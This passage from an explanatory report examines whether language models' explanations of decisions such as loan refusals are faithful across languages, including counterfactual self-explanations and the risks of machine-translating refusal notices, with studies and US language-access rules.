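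| What the model sees | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Confidence in "positive" | 72% | 61% |
| Share of signal that survives | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Testing highlighted words by deletion rather than infill can reverse the conclusion about whether they mattered. On English sentence pairs, the words that received the most attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% under deletion but 43% under infill. For Qwen2.5-7B, both tests gave about 77%, which is much better evidence that the highlighted words mattered. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the highlighted words did worse than random ones. One highlighting method repeatedly picked out "a" at the start of a film review and ignored words such as "gorgeous".

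The main tests did not use masking, the method in the Hindi experiment. In a trial with GPT-2 on film reviews, highlighted words had a win rate of 60% under deletion but only 13% under masking. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that masking produces degenerate results in models that generate text one token at a time, as Qwen and Llama do. The later Hindi experiment is therefore worth repeating with deletion and infill, though a trial on 100 reviews with one old model doesn't prove that masking distorted its results.

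They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on classifying reviews and other short texts in several languages as positive or negative. The table gives the win rates of the words that received the most attention.

| Language | Qwen, deletion | Qwen, infill | Llama, deletion | Llama, infill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 50% | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Chinese | 61% | 56% | 49% | 37% |
| Arabic | 57% | 49% | 63% | 45% |

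In Hindi, the highlighted words were no better than random for Qwen and worse than random for Llama. Words that the model itself quotes as evidence may do better. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that the words quoted by four open-weight models were faithful evidence, while highlighting methods tended to pick out structure and formatting. But the main experiment had no random comparison, so we can't tell whether its Hindi evidence beat chance in either condition.

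### Why the win rates do not rank languages

The lower faithfulness of explanations in Hindi than in Chinese in such a table may reflect differences in the texts. Basu and Chakraborty avoid concluding that explanations are less faithful in one language than another, because their texts in each language came from different sources. With GPT-2, the win rate was 16% on French film reviews and 52% on German customer feedback. When they translated the same English film reviews into both languages, French scored 38% and German 34%, so the large German advantage had come at least partly from the texts.

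Results can be unstable even for a single language. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-2's win rate on French is 49% with the same share of words highlighted. The researchers therefore report that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and removal method.

The main experiment's greatest strength is that each comparison uses the same Hindi or Chinese text twice, which avoids the problem of different texts. It was well designed to detect an effect of the requested language, but it could not show that explanations are more faithful in one language than another. Its weakness is how it measured the effect of the requested language.

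### Translated texts, small models and real refusals

Translation errors alone are unlikely to have caused the difference between conditions, since both used the same translations. They could still make the results less realistic. Two bilingual people checked 50 translations per language and found that 86% to 92% preserved the meaning. In 2% to 4%, the correct answer had changed, and the researchers removed those items. The check covered only a sample, so similar errors probably remain in the rest. The machine translations are also tidier than real applicants' writing.

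Larger models may be less affected by the language of their instructions. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), changing that language altered the scores of three leading systems by less than one point, while a small open model did better with instructions in the language of the text. But that study measured accuracy, which also barely changed in the Hindi experiment, where only the tests on the evidence showed a difference. It remains unknown whether a leading model would quote different evidence when asked to explain in English.

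None of the tasks involved a refusal, and masking works poorly for refusals. If an auditor masks either "teis sau EMI mein jaate hain" in Meena's message or her salary, the lender can no longer calculate her debt ratio. Both passages would pass the test, so the result would not show which reason a notice should give. Removing the payment figure also makes the application incomplete rather than stronger.

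According to Shanklin and colleagues, quoting evidence in a notice can mean either that the decision depended on that evidence or that the evidence was enough to produce the decision. An explanation can do well on a test of one claim and fail a test of the other. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide which claim a faithful notice makes. For credit refusals, they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the standard for approval, because a notice should show where the application fell short. An auditor would therefore learn more by replacing Meena's payments with an amount that just meets the limit than by hiding them.

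### Should staff rely on English explanations?

Banerjee and colleagues recommend auditing explanations in the language of the input and treating English ones as summaries. Even without their scores, there is good reason to check the original text, because an English explanation that Meena missed instalments may look reasonable until someone compares it with her message, which says only that she pays them.

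However, the auditor has to test the explanation that the lender uses. If staff act on the English version, testing a second explanation in Hindi is not enough, for the same reason that a second reasoning trace in Yoruba could not replace the first. A lender could instead have the model explain its decision in Hindi and translate that explanation for staff, though the experiment did not test this.

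Treating English explanations as summaries is sensible even if the measured effect turns out to be an artefact, because all three scores test only the quoted passages. A model could quote "teis sau EMI mein jaate hain", pass the masking test, and still describe the payments in English as missed. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend using explanations that models write about themselves to communicate the results of more faithful methods. They also recommend a fixed output format and a step that checks the wording against those results.

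An explanation labeled a summary can still do harm. If staff draft the refusal notice from it, any mistake in the summary becomes a false reason in the notice. The results also don't justify treating a Hindi explanation as a reliable record of the decision. When Qwen explained its decisions on Hindi sentence pairs in Hindi, the evidence it quoted was enough to reproduce the decision only a quarter of the time. For a lender that applies a fixed debt limit, the calculation itself is a better source than an explanation in either language.

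## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

A fixed debt limit also gives Meena a target. Since 43% of $5,000 is $2,150, her lender can write, "We would have approved your loan with debt payments of $2,150 a month or less." She learns from this counterfactual explanation which fact counted and how much it has to change. If the lender wrote only "excessive obligations in relation to income," she would have to guess how much to cut.

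Anyone who can run the lender's system can check the claim by changing $2,300 to $2,150 and running the decision again. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) cites earlier arguments that counterfactuals suit human reasoning and right-to-explanation laws better than feature-importance scores do.

Suppose the lender tells Meena to cut her monthly payments to $500. She would get the loan, but she would have cut her payments by $1,800 when $150 was enough. If the lender tells her $2,250 instead, she may refinance, reapply and be refused again, because $2,250 is still 45% of her income. Researchers call a counterfactual valid if it changes the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would do so. The $500 figure is valid but far from minimal, and the $2,250 figure is not valid.

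A valid and minimal counterfactual can still leave out a factor that affected the decision. Suppose a model allowed debt payments of up to 43% of income for applications in English, but only 40% for those that mix Hindi and English. Telling Meena to reduce her monthly payments to $2,000 would be sound advice, but she would never learn that the limit would have been $150 higher if she had written in English. To find that out, the lender would have to vary the language as well as the payments, as in the paired loan applications.

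### Counterfactuals in six languages

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) to write counterfactuals in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The counterfactuals explained the decisions of a separate, much smaller classifier, a multilingual version of BERT. In the inference task, the classifier judged sentence pairs like the one about the umbrella, and in the topic task, it sorted sentences into seven topics, such as politics and health.

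Each model picked out the words that seemed to drive the decision and replaced them with words that should lead to a different one. In the example the researchers gave the models, a sentence's topic changes from sports to health when an athlete setting a marathon record becomes a patient improving in rehabilitation. The models wrote these counterfactuals directly in each language. They also wrote them in English and translated them into the other five languages.

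If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's decision on a text, *x*′ the edited text and *N* the number of texts, then

label flip rate = (number of texts where *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *N*.

Any change of decision counts. If a model tries to turn a sentence about politics into one about health and the classifier then labels it travel, that is a flip. (A refusal has only one alternative, so this matters less for loans.)

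To measure how much of the text survived, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), representing its meaning. They averaged this score over all the texts:

textual similarity = *e*(*x*) · *e*(*x*′) / (‖*e*(*x*)‖ × ‖*e*(*x*′)‖).

An unchanged text scores 1. The table gives Llama's label flip rates.

| Language | Inference, direct | Inference, translated | Topics, direct | Topics, translated |
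| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 50.88% | – | 87.25% | – |
| Spanish | 44.70% | 50.04% | 83.33% | 73.53% |
| German | 42.25% | 47.58% | 78.43% | 86.27% |
| Hindi | 41.33% | 44.66% | 85.29% | 83.82% |
| Arabic | 36.91% | 45.14% | 88.73% | 86.27% |
| Swahili | 34.42% | 44.78% | 91.18% | 85.29% |

No single ranking of languages holds for both tasks. On the inference task, all three models had their lowest direct flip rate in Swahili. But on the topic task, Llama did better in Swahili than in English while changing less of the text (a similarity of 0.78, against 0.62 in English).

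The classifier may account for much of this. It labelled 82% of the English sentence pairs correctly but only 52% of the Swahili ones, where guessing would get about a third right. Its accuracy on topics was 88% in English, 70% in Swahili and 38% in Arabic, so the Arabic topic figures mean very little. A classifier that is inaccurate in a language might change its label after almost any edit, or keep the same label when a word that should matter is changed. The label flip rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the model that wrote the counterfactual, and comparing the edits with random ones would help to separate the two effects.

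The models also made different edits in different languages. The English, German and Spanish versions tended to replace the same words, while the Arabic and Swahili ones differed. When Llama or Gemma explains a loan refusal, two applicants with the same finances might get different advice because one wrote in Spanish and the other in Swahili. Nobody has tested this on refusals, though, and there are far more ways to change the topic of a sentence than to reduce a debt.

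### What translation adds and what it costs

Translated counterfactuals flipped the decision more often than direct ones in 22 of the 30 comparisons across models, languages and tasks. They also changed much more of the text. For Llama's inference counterfactuals, similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.77 in Spanish and from 0.85 to 0.71 in Hindi. Wang and colleagues report an average fall of about 15%, but their published scores give an average of about 24%. The Swahili drop from 0.89 to 0.34 may be partly an artefact, because the same software rates even unedited Swahili texts as unlike their counterparts in other languages.

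Translation makes the edited message much less similar to the original because it rewords everything, including the parts that the model had not changed in English. If a lender edited an English version of Meena's message and translated the result into Hindi, the payments would change, but "monthly salary", "EMI" and the word order might change too. If the system then approved her, nobody could tell which change caused the approval.

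Counterfactuals can have a high flip rate without making sense. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations from 0 to 100, where 33 meant that some of the meaning survived. Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili topic sentences averaged 8. Yet its translated Swahili counterfactuals flipped the classifier's decision 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those it wrote directly in Swahili. The raters saw only ten sentences, but the classifier probably changed its answer because the text had stopped making sense. A lender's system could approve a garbled application for the same reason, and advice based on that approval would be worthless to the applicant.

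### Copying, negation, inconsistency and language confusion

The researchers found four common errors in the direct counterfactuals. The notices in the table are invented.

| Error | What the models did | Invented notice to Meena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Returned the original text unchanged | "We would have approved you with payments of $2,300 a month." |
| Negation | Added a word such as "not" and changed little else | "We would have approved you if your payments were not 46% of your income." |
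| Inconsistency | Added something that contradicts the rest | "We would have approved you if you had no debts and paid $2,150 a month towards them." |
| Language confusion | Wrote in the wrong language, often English | Meena asks for Hindi, and the sentence about $2,150 arrives in English. |

On average, the models copied 6.7% of the sentences in the topic task and 2.1% of those in the inference task. Language confusion mostly affected lower-resource languages such as Arabic and Swahili. Negation often failed to change the classifier's decision. Even if it succeeded, it would make a poor notice, because "not 46%" also includes payments of 50%.

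Running the decision again exposes the copied notice, because Meena's own figures lead to another refusal. It may miss the contradictory notice, since a language model might well approve an applicant described as both having no debts and repaying them. The English notice would also pass, because its figure is correct. Software can catch copying and most cases of the wrong language, but the other two errors require a human reader, and the researchers found this checking very time-consuming.

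### When a model explains its own decision

A lender that uses a scoring model to decide and a language model to write the notice has a setup much like this experiment's. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether a language model that does both jobs is better at identifying what would have changed its decision. Four small models classified texts in seven languages and then edited each text to change their own decision.

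Results varied more by model than by language. When sorting Bible verses by theme, Qwen3-8B changed its decision in 56% of English cases but only 11% of Swahili ones. Gemma 3 4B changed its decision slightly more often in Swahili (57%) than in English (53%). Translation again changed more decisions in many cases, but often to the wrong category. Gemma 3 4B's translated German verses changed its decision 87% of the time but led to the intended theme only 32% of the time.

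The researchers then trained the models on pairs of their own counterfactuals, teaching them to prefer those that changed the decision with few edits. The flip rate rose by 12.55% on average without larger edits, copying fell by 58%, and answers in the wrong language fell by about half. Qwen3-8B's flip rate on the verses in Swahili rose from 11% to 27%, compared with 72% in English. When the researchers stopped rewarding short edits, the same model's flip rate on English topic sentences rose from 74% to 93%, but similarity dropped from 0.66 to 0.35. No human judged these counterfactuals, so we don't know whether the better scores would help an applicant.

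Even in English, larger models struggle to find the point at which their own decision changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. They put every possible combination of facts to each model, up to 1,936 per task, and so knew exactly which inputs would change its decision. This let them measure how far a valid counterfactual overshot:

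excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*),

where *d* is the distance between two inputs, *x*\* is the nearest input that changes the decision, and 1 is the widest distance in the data.

When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, o3's answers changed its decision every time but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To push a house above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the biggest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This is like telling Meena to clear all her debts. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On income, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task.

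One cause may be that the models don't try to predict their own decisions. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, Mayne and colleagues found that it treated the decision as another system's and never considered what it would decide itself. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Most of these models are now well out of date, but the tasks were much simpler than a loan application.

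A newer experiment looks more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten Llama and Qwen models could edit English film reviews and sentence pairs in ways that changed the models' own decisions. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and model family, and the largest in 87% to 94%. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text.

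The two results are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness to the original, not distance from the smallest edit that would have worked. Turning a bad review into a good one also takes no precision, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves the text well past any decision boundary. Meeting a debt limit does take precision, because an applicant who misses it slightly is refused again.

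### Changing only the stated reasons

The test closest to an adverse decision used 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues let Llama 3.3 70B rewrite these scenarios freely, 90% of its counterfactuals changed its decision, compared with 47% when it had to name the parts of the text behind its decision and change only those. All seven models in the experiment did worse under this restriction.

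If the named parts had been the whole reason for the decision, changing them enough should have reversed it. Perhaps the model changed them too little, but a lender that copies a model's stated reasons into a notice should worry that those reasons are incomplete. The test also ran in both directions, so some counterfactuals turned an approval into a refusal, which doesn't help an applicant. Kalyvas and colleagues saw a milder version of the first problem when they asked a model to list the key words before making its edits. This brought the edits closer to the evidence that humans had highlighted, but often made them less likely to change the decision.

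A lender has to run this check in a new conversation, because in the same conversation the check would mostly measure whether the model is consistent with its earlier output. In a task about people's incomes, 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals changed its answer as intended when it was given only the edited text, compared with 99% when its earlier answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in the context.

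### Making the change instead of asking about it

A lender that can run its own system can test what would have changed a decision by editing the prompt and running it again, without asking the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to investigate unexpected model behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation with 5 to 15 such edits cost about $1 to $2.

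Researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so the researchers found no sign of special self-knowledge. Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The explanations gave confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong and misled strong predictors.

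For Meena, the lender can edit one phrase of her message, replacing "teis sau" (2,300) with "ikkis sau pachaas" (2,150), and run the decision perhaps 30 times. It should keep her mixture of Hindi and English, because testing the new figure in an English translation might lead it to promise her an approval that the system would give only to an English speaker. Where a model weighs the whole application and has no fixed limit, the lender can try different payment levels and report the highest that reliably leads to approval. It should try more than a few, because some models, like Gemma-2-9B, may not treat lower debts as better.

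A language model can still help by proposing changes for the lender to test. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) fed the result of each attempt back to the model and let it try again. This balanced validity and minimality better than three existing methods, and people in a user study preferred the results for completeness, feasibility and overall satisfaction. Reading a model's explanations also helped participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) predict its answers to altered questions more accurately, though the benefit depended on how the researchers altered them.

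Neither result shows that a refused applicant would follow such advice or succeed by doing so. Meena may need six months to cut her payments by $150, and the lender could lower its limit or replace its model in the meantime. "We would have approved your loan" is a claim about the past, but she will probably read it as a promise, so the notice should state how long the figure will remain valid.

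## Official notices translated by machine

An applicant who cannot read English cannot use an English explanation of what would have changed the decision. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The federal government defines this as speaking English less than "very well". An office can machine-translate a correct English explanation in seconds, but the translation may change the reason for the decision or what the applicant has to do next.

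### New Jersey's translation assistant

Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, and state agencies decide who qualifies. Workers with limited English are half as likely to receive it as those whose main language is English, according to U.S. Digital Response's *AI translation assistants for unemployment insurance benefits* (2024). The nonprofit wrote this toolkit after working with New Jersey's labor department. (Language is not the only cause of the gap, since these workers also more often have irregular jobs that complicate a claim.)

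The toolkit is a guide for agency staff on using a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude to translate unemployment documents. Staff give the model a glossary of unemployment terms, a Spanish style guide and ready-made instructions. The model first rewrites the official English in plain English, and staff test that version on users and correct it. The model then translates the corrected version into Spanish. Staff also test the translation and store it for reuse. Native speakers edit the Spanish, and experts on unemployment benefits check the content.

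In a pilot with New Jersey, this process was three times faster. The model's translations received an accuracy rating above 90%, but the toolkit does not explain what the 90% is a percentage of. Eleven Spanish speakers from six countries found very little difference between the model's translations and expert human ones. But claimants are better at judging clarity than accuracy, because someone who reads only the Spanish cannot notice that a condition was left out.

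The toolkit's most impressive figures come from a redesigned online form, which the state launched in English and Spanish before it tried generative AI. The average time to complete an application fell from four hours to under 30 minutes, and Spanish speakers now finish as quickly as English speakers. These gains suggest that good Spanish is worth having, but they aren't evidence that a model can write it. The pilot itself produced a glossary, not letters refusing benefits.

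U.S. Digital Response also advises staff to remove personal information before they use the model. This is easy with standard wording but harder with the sentence a refused claimant most needs, which covers what happened, when, and at which employer.

### What happened to "discharged"

The toolkit shows one definition at every stage. In the original English, an employer may discharge someone for lateness, poor performance or "failure to meet deadlines or quotas". The plain English version mentions being frequently late, performing poorly and missing deadlines, but not quotas. Ana, an invented claimant whose employer fired her for packing too few boxes, might not recognise her own case in that version. The omission predates the translation, so a reviewer who compared the Spanish with the plain English would not find it.

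The model then translated "discharged" as "despido con causa" (dismissal with cause) and added that it is also called "despido justificado" (justified dismissal). The English means only that the employer ended the job for some reason other than a lack of work. Ana may be disputing that the dismissal was justified, and she could take the phrase to mean that the agency has already sided with her employer.

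The human editor deleted "despido justificado" but kept "con causa", put the English word "fired" in the heading, and changed "benefits" to "unemployment benefits". These edits support the toolkit's advice to have a native speaker edit the output. For agencies without bilingual staff, the toolkit suggests having the model write several versions and scoring them with a rubric, and says the model can do the scoring itself. But a model that produces "despido justificado" may well give it the top score.

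### The Commission on Civil Rights on overreliance

The strongest official warning about machine translation is in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an independent, bipartisan federal agency. The Commission's research staff wrote the report, a majority of the commissioners adopted the findings, and the chair sent it to the president and Congress on 18 May 2026. The report focuses on hospitals and on SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food.

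The Commission lists "overreliance on machine translation" as a recurring problem. Chi-Ser Tran, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, testified that staff sometimes turn to Google Translate because reaching a telephone interpreter means dialling a number, entering a code and waiting. The Commission considers the technology much improved and cost-effective and does not want agencies to give it up, but it recommends that human reviewers check the output. It says the best translations are those that a second translator or the affected community has also reviewed.

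The report does not establish how often agencies send machine-translated refusals or how many of those contain mistakes. Its staff examined 80 county websites and found that 44% linked to machine translation, but a web page that a reader chooses to translate is different from a letter about their benefits. The staff also surveyed 121 community organisations, but only 20 replied.

Complaints are a poor guide too. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, told the Commission that its civil rights office received 6,800 complaints between 2019 and 2024, 12 of them about language access. The Commission calls this a positive sign but adds that people with limited English may not know their rights or be able to complain. Mistranslations are especially likely to go unreported, because people who depend on a translation usually can't tell when it is wrong.

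This may be partly why verified examples from refusal notices seem scarce. The Commission describes a well-documented error from a public website. In 2021, the Virginia Department of Health wrote in English that the COVID-19 vaccine was "not required", which was machine-translated into Spanish as "not necessary". As Tran pointed out, a reader could conclude that nobody needed the vaccine, when health experts strongly recommended it.

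### Small errors in a refusal notice

The same mistake could make Ana lose her benefits. Suppose the agency refuses her claim and sends her a notice in mid-April 2027. The sentences in the table are invented.

| English notice | What the Spanish tells Ana | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are not required to attend the appeal hearing." | Her attendance is not necessary | Stays at home, so nobody answers her employer's account |
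| "You do not have to repay the $1,200 you received." | She has to repay it | Borrows $1,200 to pay a debt she does not owe |
| "You must appeal by 05/04/2027." | The same date, in the same figures | Reads it as 5 April, thinks she is too late and does not appeal |
| "You must keep filing weekly claims while you appeal." | She can keep filing | Stops filing, wins her appeal and gets nothing for those weeks |

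Every word in the third translation is correct, but the date can be misread. Americans put the month first, so the deadline is 4 May. Most Spanish-speaking countries put the day first, which would make it 5 April. Writing out the month would prevent the mistake.

In every row, the notice could still give the true reason for the refusal, so an agency that checked only whether the translation kept the reason would approve all four. The Spanish would also read naturally, which makes these errors more dangerous than gibberish, because Ana would probably ask someone about a garbled sentence.

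### Error rates in hospital discharge instructions

Researchers have studied machine translation more closely in hospitals than in benefit offices. Discharge instructions tell patients what to do at home. As with refusal notices, people must act on them without help and may suffer if they misunderstand. The Commission cites a 2021 study in which Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Accuracy was 94% in Spanish and 90% in Tagalog, but 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

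Language models did not immediately solve the problem. The Commission also cites a 2024 comparison by Rao, McGee and Seideman, in which ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese. In Russian, ChatGPT mistranslated 35.6% of the sentences and Google Translate 41.6%.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025) compared AI with human professionals, which is the more useful comparison. Professional translators scored 148 sections in each language, from 34 sets of instructions, without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. The table gives the share with at least one error serious enough to affect the patient's care.

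| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets, AI | Whole sets, professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI's translations had as few bad sections as the professionals' translations. Eight of the AI's full sets contained serious errors, compared with four of the professionals', but the difference is too small to rule out chance. In Somali, hardly any of the AI's translated instructions were safe to use. An agency that tested a system only in Spanish and then used it for Somali would be making a serious mistake.

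Whole sets do worse than sections because one bad section is enough to spoil a set. If each section has a probability *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent, then a document with *k* sections has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 7%, a notice with six such sections would have a 35% chance of a serious error. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but a supplier that advertises 93% accuracy could still get a large share of its notices wrong.

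More than half of the professional translators' Chinese instruction sets contained a serious error, so hiring a translator does not guarantee a correct notice. The scores may be too harsh, since translators rather than doctors graded the errors, and they do not show that any patient was harmed.

Newer systems may do better. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a pilot at a single hospital, found Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations clinically acceptable. Reviewers flagged one case because Spanish vocabulary differs between regions. But the pilot didn't compare the model with human translators, and it tested only Spanish, the language in which the older systems did best.

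These rates may not carry over exactly to refusals. Doctors often write discharge instructions in a hurry, with typing errors and missing words, while a benefits office can edit a standard letter before translating it. But refusal notices depend on legal distinctions, such as the one between "not required" and "not necessary", which a translation can easily blur. The gap between Spanish and Somali is much more likely to carry over, because a model trained on little Somali will be weaker in it whatever the document is about.

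### Why lenders don't translate

Many lenders avoid translation errors by sending notices only in English. In *Cracking the Code*, written for the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, Cabañez (2024) argues that this harms borrowers who know little English. They turn to relatives, sometimes their children, who may misunderstand financial terms or leave out bad news. An oral explanation also leaves the borrower with nothing to consult later. In interviews and focus groups that federal housing regulators commissioned, even people who spoke some English wanted a translated document to check their understanding.

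Cabañez also cites a federal study of 16 large mortgage companies. It followed borrowers who were behind on their payments and had no relief plan after a temporary pause in payments ended. The number of these borrowers fell over time among English speakers but stayed the same among people with limited English. Language may not fully explain the difference, since the two groups probably differ in income too. The study covered existing borrowers rather than applicants whom lenders had refused.

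Lenders give several reasons for not translating:

- They fear legal liability if they serve some languages but not others, or translate the first documents in a loan but not the later ones.
- They worry that asking customers which language they prefer will raise expectations that they cannot meet.
- Some state laws require translations only from businesses that negotiate or advertise in another language, so a lender may think it safest to use English throughout.

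California has a law of this last kind. A business that negotiates mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean must translate the contract before the customer signs it. A refused applicant has no contract to sign, so this law wouldn't help Meena even if it covered Hindi.

Cabañez finds the lenders' reasons unconvincing. The proposed question about preferred language came with a disclaimer that services might not be available, and the CFPB's 2021 statement assured lenders that they could add languages in phases. The lenders' fear of liability has become more reasonable since that statement was withdrawn. Cabañez suspects that money matters more, because translation costs money and companies often benefit when customers are confused. That seems especially plausible for refusals, since a lender earns nothing from the people it turns away.

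Machine translation nearly eliminates the cost but increases the liability, because a lender that sends a mistranslated Hindi notice has told the applicant something false. Shared translations would address both problems. Federal housing agencies have published model mortgage documents in five languages. A regulator could similarly publish translations of the 23 standard reasons on the federal sample refusal form, and lenders would then have to translate only the details of each case.

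### Which notices a human must check

US health care has an explicit rule on this. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under it that covers machine translation. According to the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

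1. The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
2. Accuracy is essential.
3. The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment meets the first condition and probably all three. The regulation applies to insurance marketplaces and the health plans they sell as well as to hospitals (National Health Law Program, 2024). HHS said when it proposed the regulation that every study it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*.

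The regulation doesn't say that the review must come before the notice goes out. A December 2024 letter from HHS to health organisations about the language rules calls for review "as soon as practicable", according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. An insurer might argue that it can send a refusal first and correct it later. Correcting a translation after sending it would make sense in an emergency, when a patient needs some information immediately, but not for a refusal, because the patient could miss the appeal deadline before the correction arrived.

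The human-review requirement appears to remain in force after two legal changes. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, which HHS (2026) describes as the parts on gender identity. The language provisions were still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. That same week, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending liability for "disparate impact", meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, reports that this change took effect immediately and without public comment. The change amended the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which are separate from the Section 1557 regulation. But Section 1557's ban on national-origin discrimination comes from Title VI, so an insurer could try to argue that the human-review requirement now goes too far.

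Ana's unemployment agency is not a health programme, so she has to rely on a different law. Title VI forbids discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and for decades federal agencies interpreted this as requiring reasonable help with language. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked the order behind much of that policy, though his new order does not require agencies to stop translating. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), which later did the same. The Labor Department, which oversees unemployment insurance, made the same change from 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026).

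If careless translation caused Spanish speakers to miss appeals, their state's agency could now reply that it had not intended to discriminate. Ana can therefore no longer use an argument that suited her case, though Title VI still covers deliberate discrimination, and other federal and state laws may require language help.

Federal policy also now favours machine translation. In a July 2025 memo, the attorney general encouraged agencies to save money through "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". Under the memo, translations should be accurate and carry a note that the English version is authoritative. That note protects the agency more than the reader. If a federal agency's Spanish notice gave Ana the wrong deadline, she would be expected to rely on the English version, which she cannot read.

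State rules vary. Colorado's duty of reasonable access does not mention human review. New Jersey requires agencies to translate documents about losing or being denied benefits into the seven languages most common among residents with limited English. The *Language Access Plan* (2025) of the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs, which runs housing and energy aid, leaves this work to contractors and allows automated tools only for identifying a person's language. The plan is far stricter about machine translation than the labor department's toolkit, but it is less strict about human translators. Its quality checklist includes using vetted contractors, but the boxes for monitoring their work and periodically testing translated documents are blank. Given what happened with the Chinese discharge instructions, this seems to place too much trust in professionals.

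Checking every notice by hand would be expensive, but an agency can avoid most of the work. Two translators can agree once on the standard sentences, including the one about the hearing. Software can then insert the amount and the date, with the month written out. Only sentences written for a particular claimant, such as the one about the boxes in Ana's notice, would need a fresh review.

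## Checking an explanation the auditor cannot read

A fresh review requires someone who reads the language, and many lenders and agencies employ nobody who does. Their staff can still use back-translation, in which a program translates the translation back into the original language so that they can compare it with the original text. They can also use quality estimation, in which software scores a translation without a correct one to compare it with. Either method can help show whether Meena's Hindi notice matches the English draft, but not whether the draft gives the real reasons for her refusal.

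### Approving a translation without reading it

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested both aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese translation from Google Translate. For each sentence, they decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

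They first did this without help. Then 35 of them saw the sentences again with Google's back-translation into English, and the other 30 saw them again with one of three labels based on a quality estimation score. The labels ranged from a statement that the meaning was consistent to a warning that significant parts were missing. Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had agreed on how much each could harm a patient.

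The main measure rewards physicians for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

score = (1/*S*) × Σ (±*c*/5),

where *S* is the number of sentences, *c* is the confidence rating, and the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. Someone who was always right and fully confident would score 100%. The quality labels raised the average from 11.2% to 19.6%. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9% to 8.6%, which could be chance.

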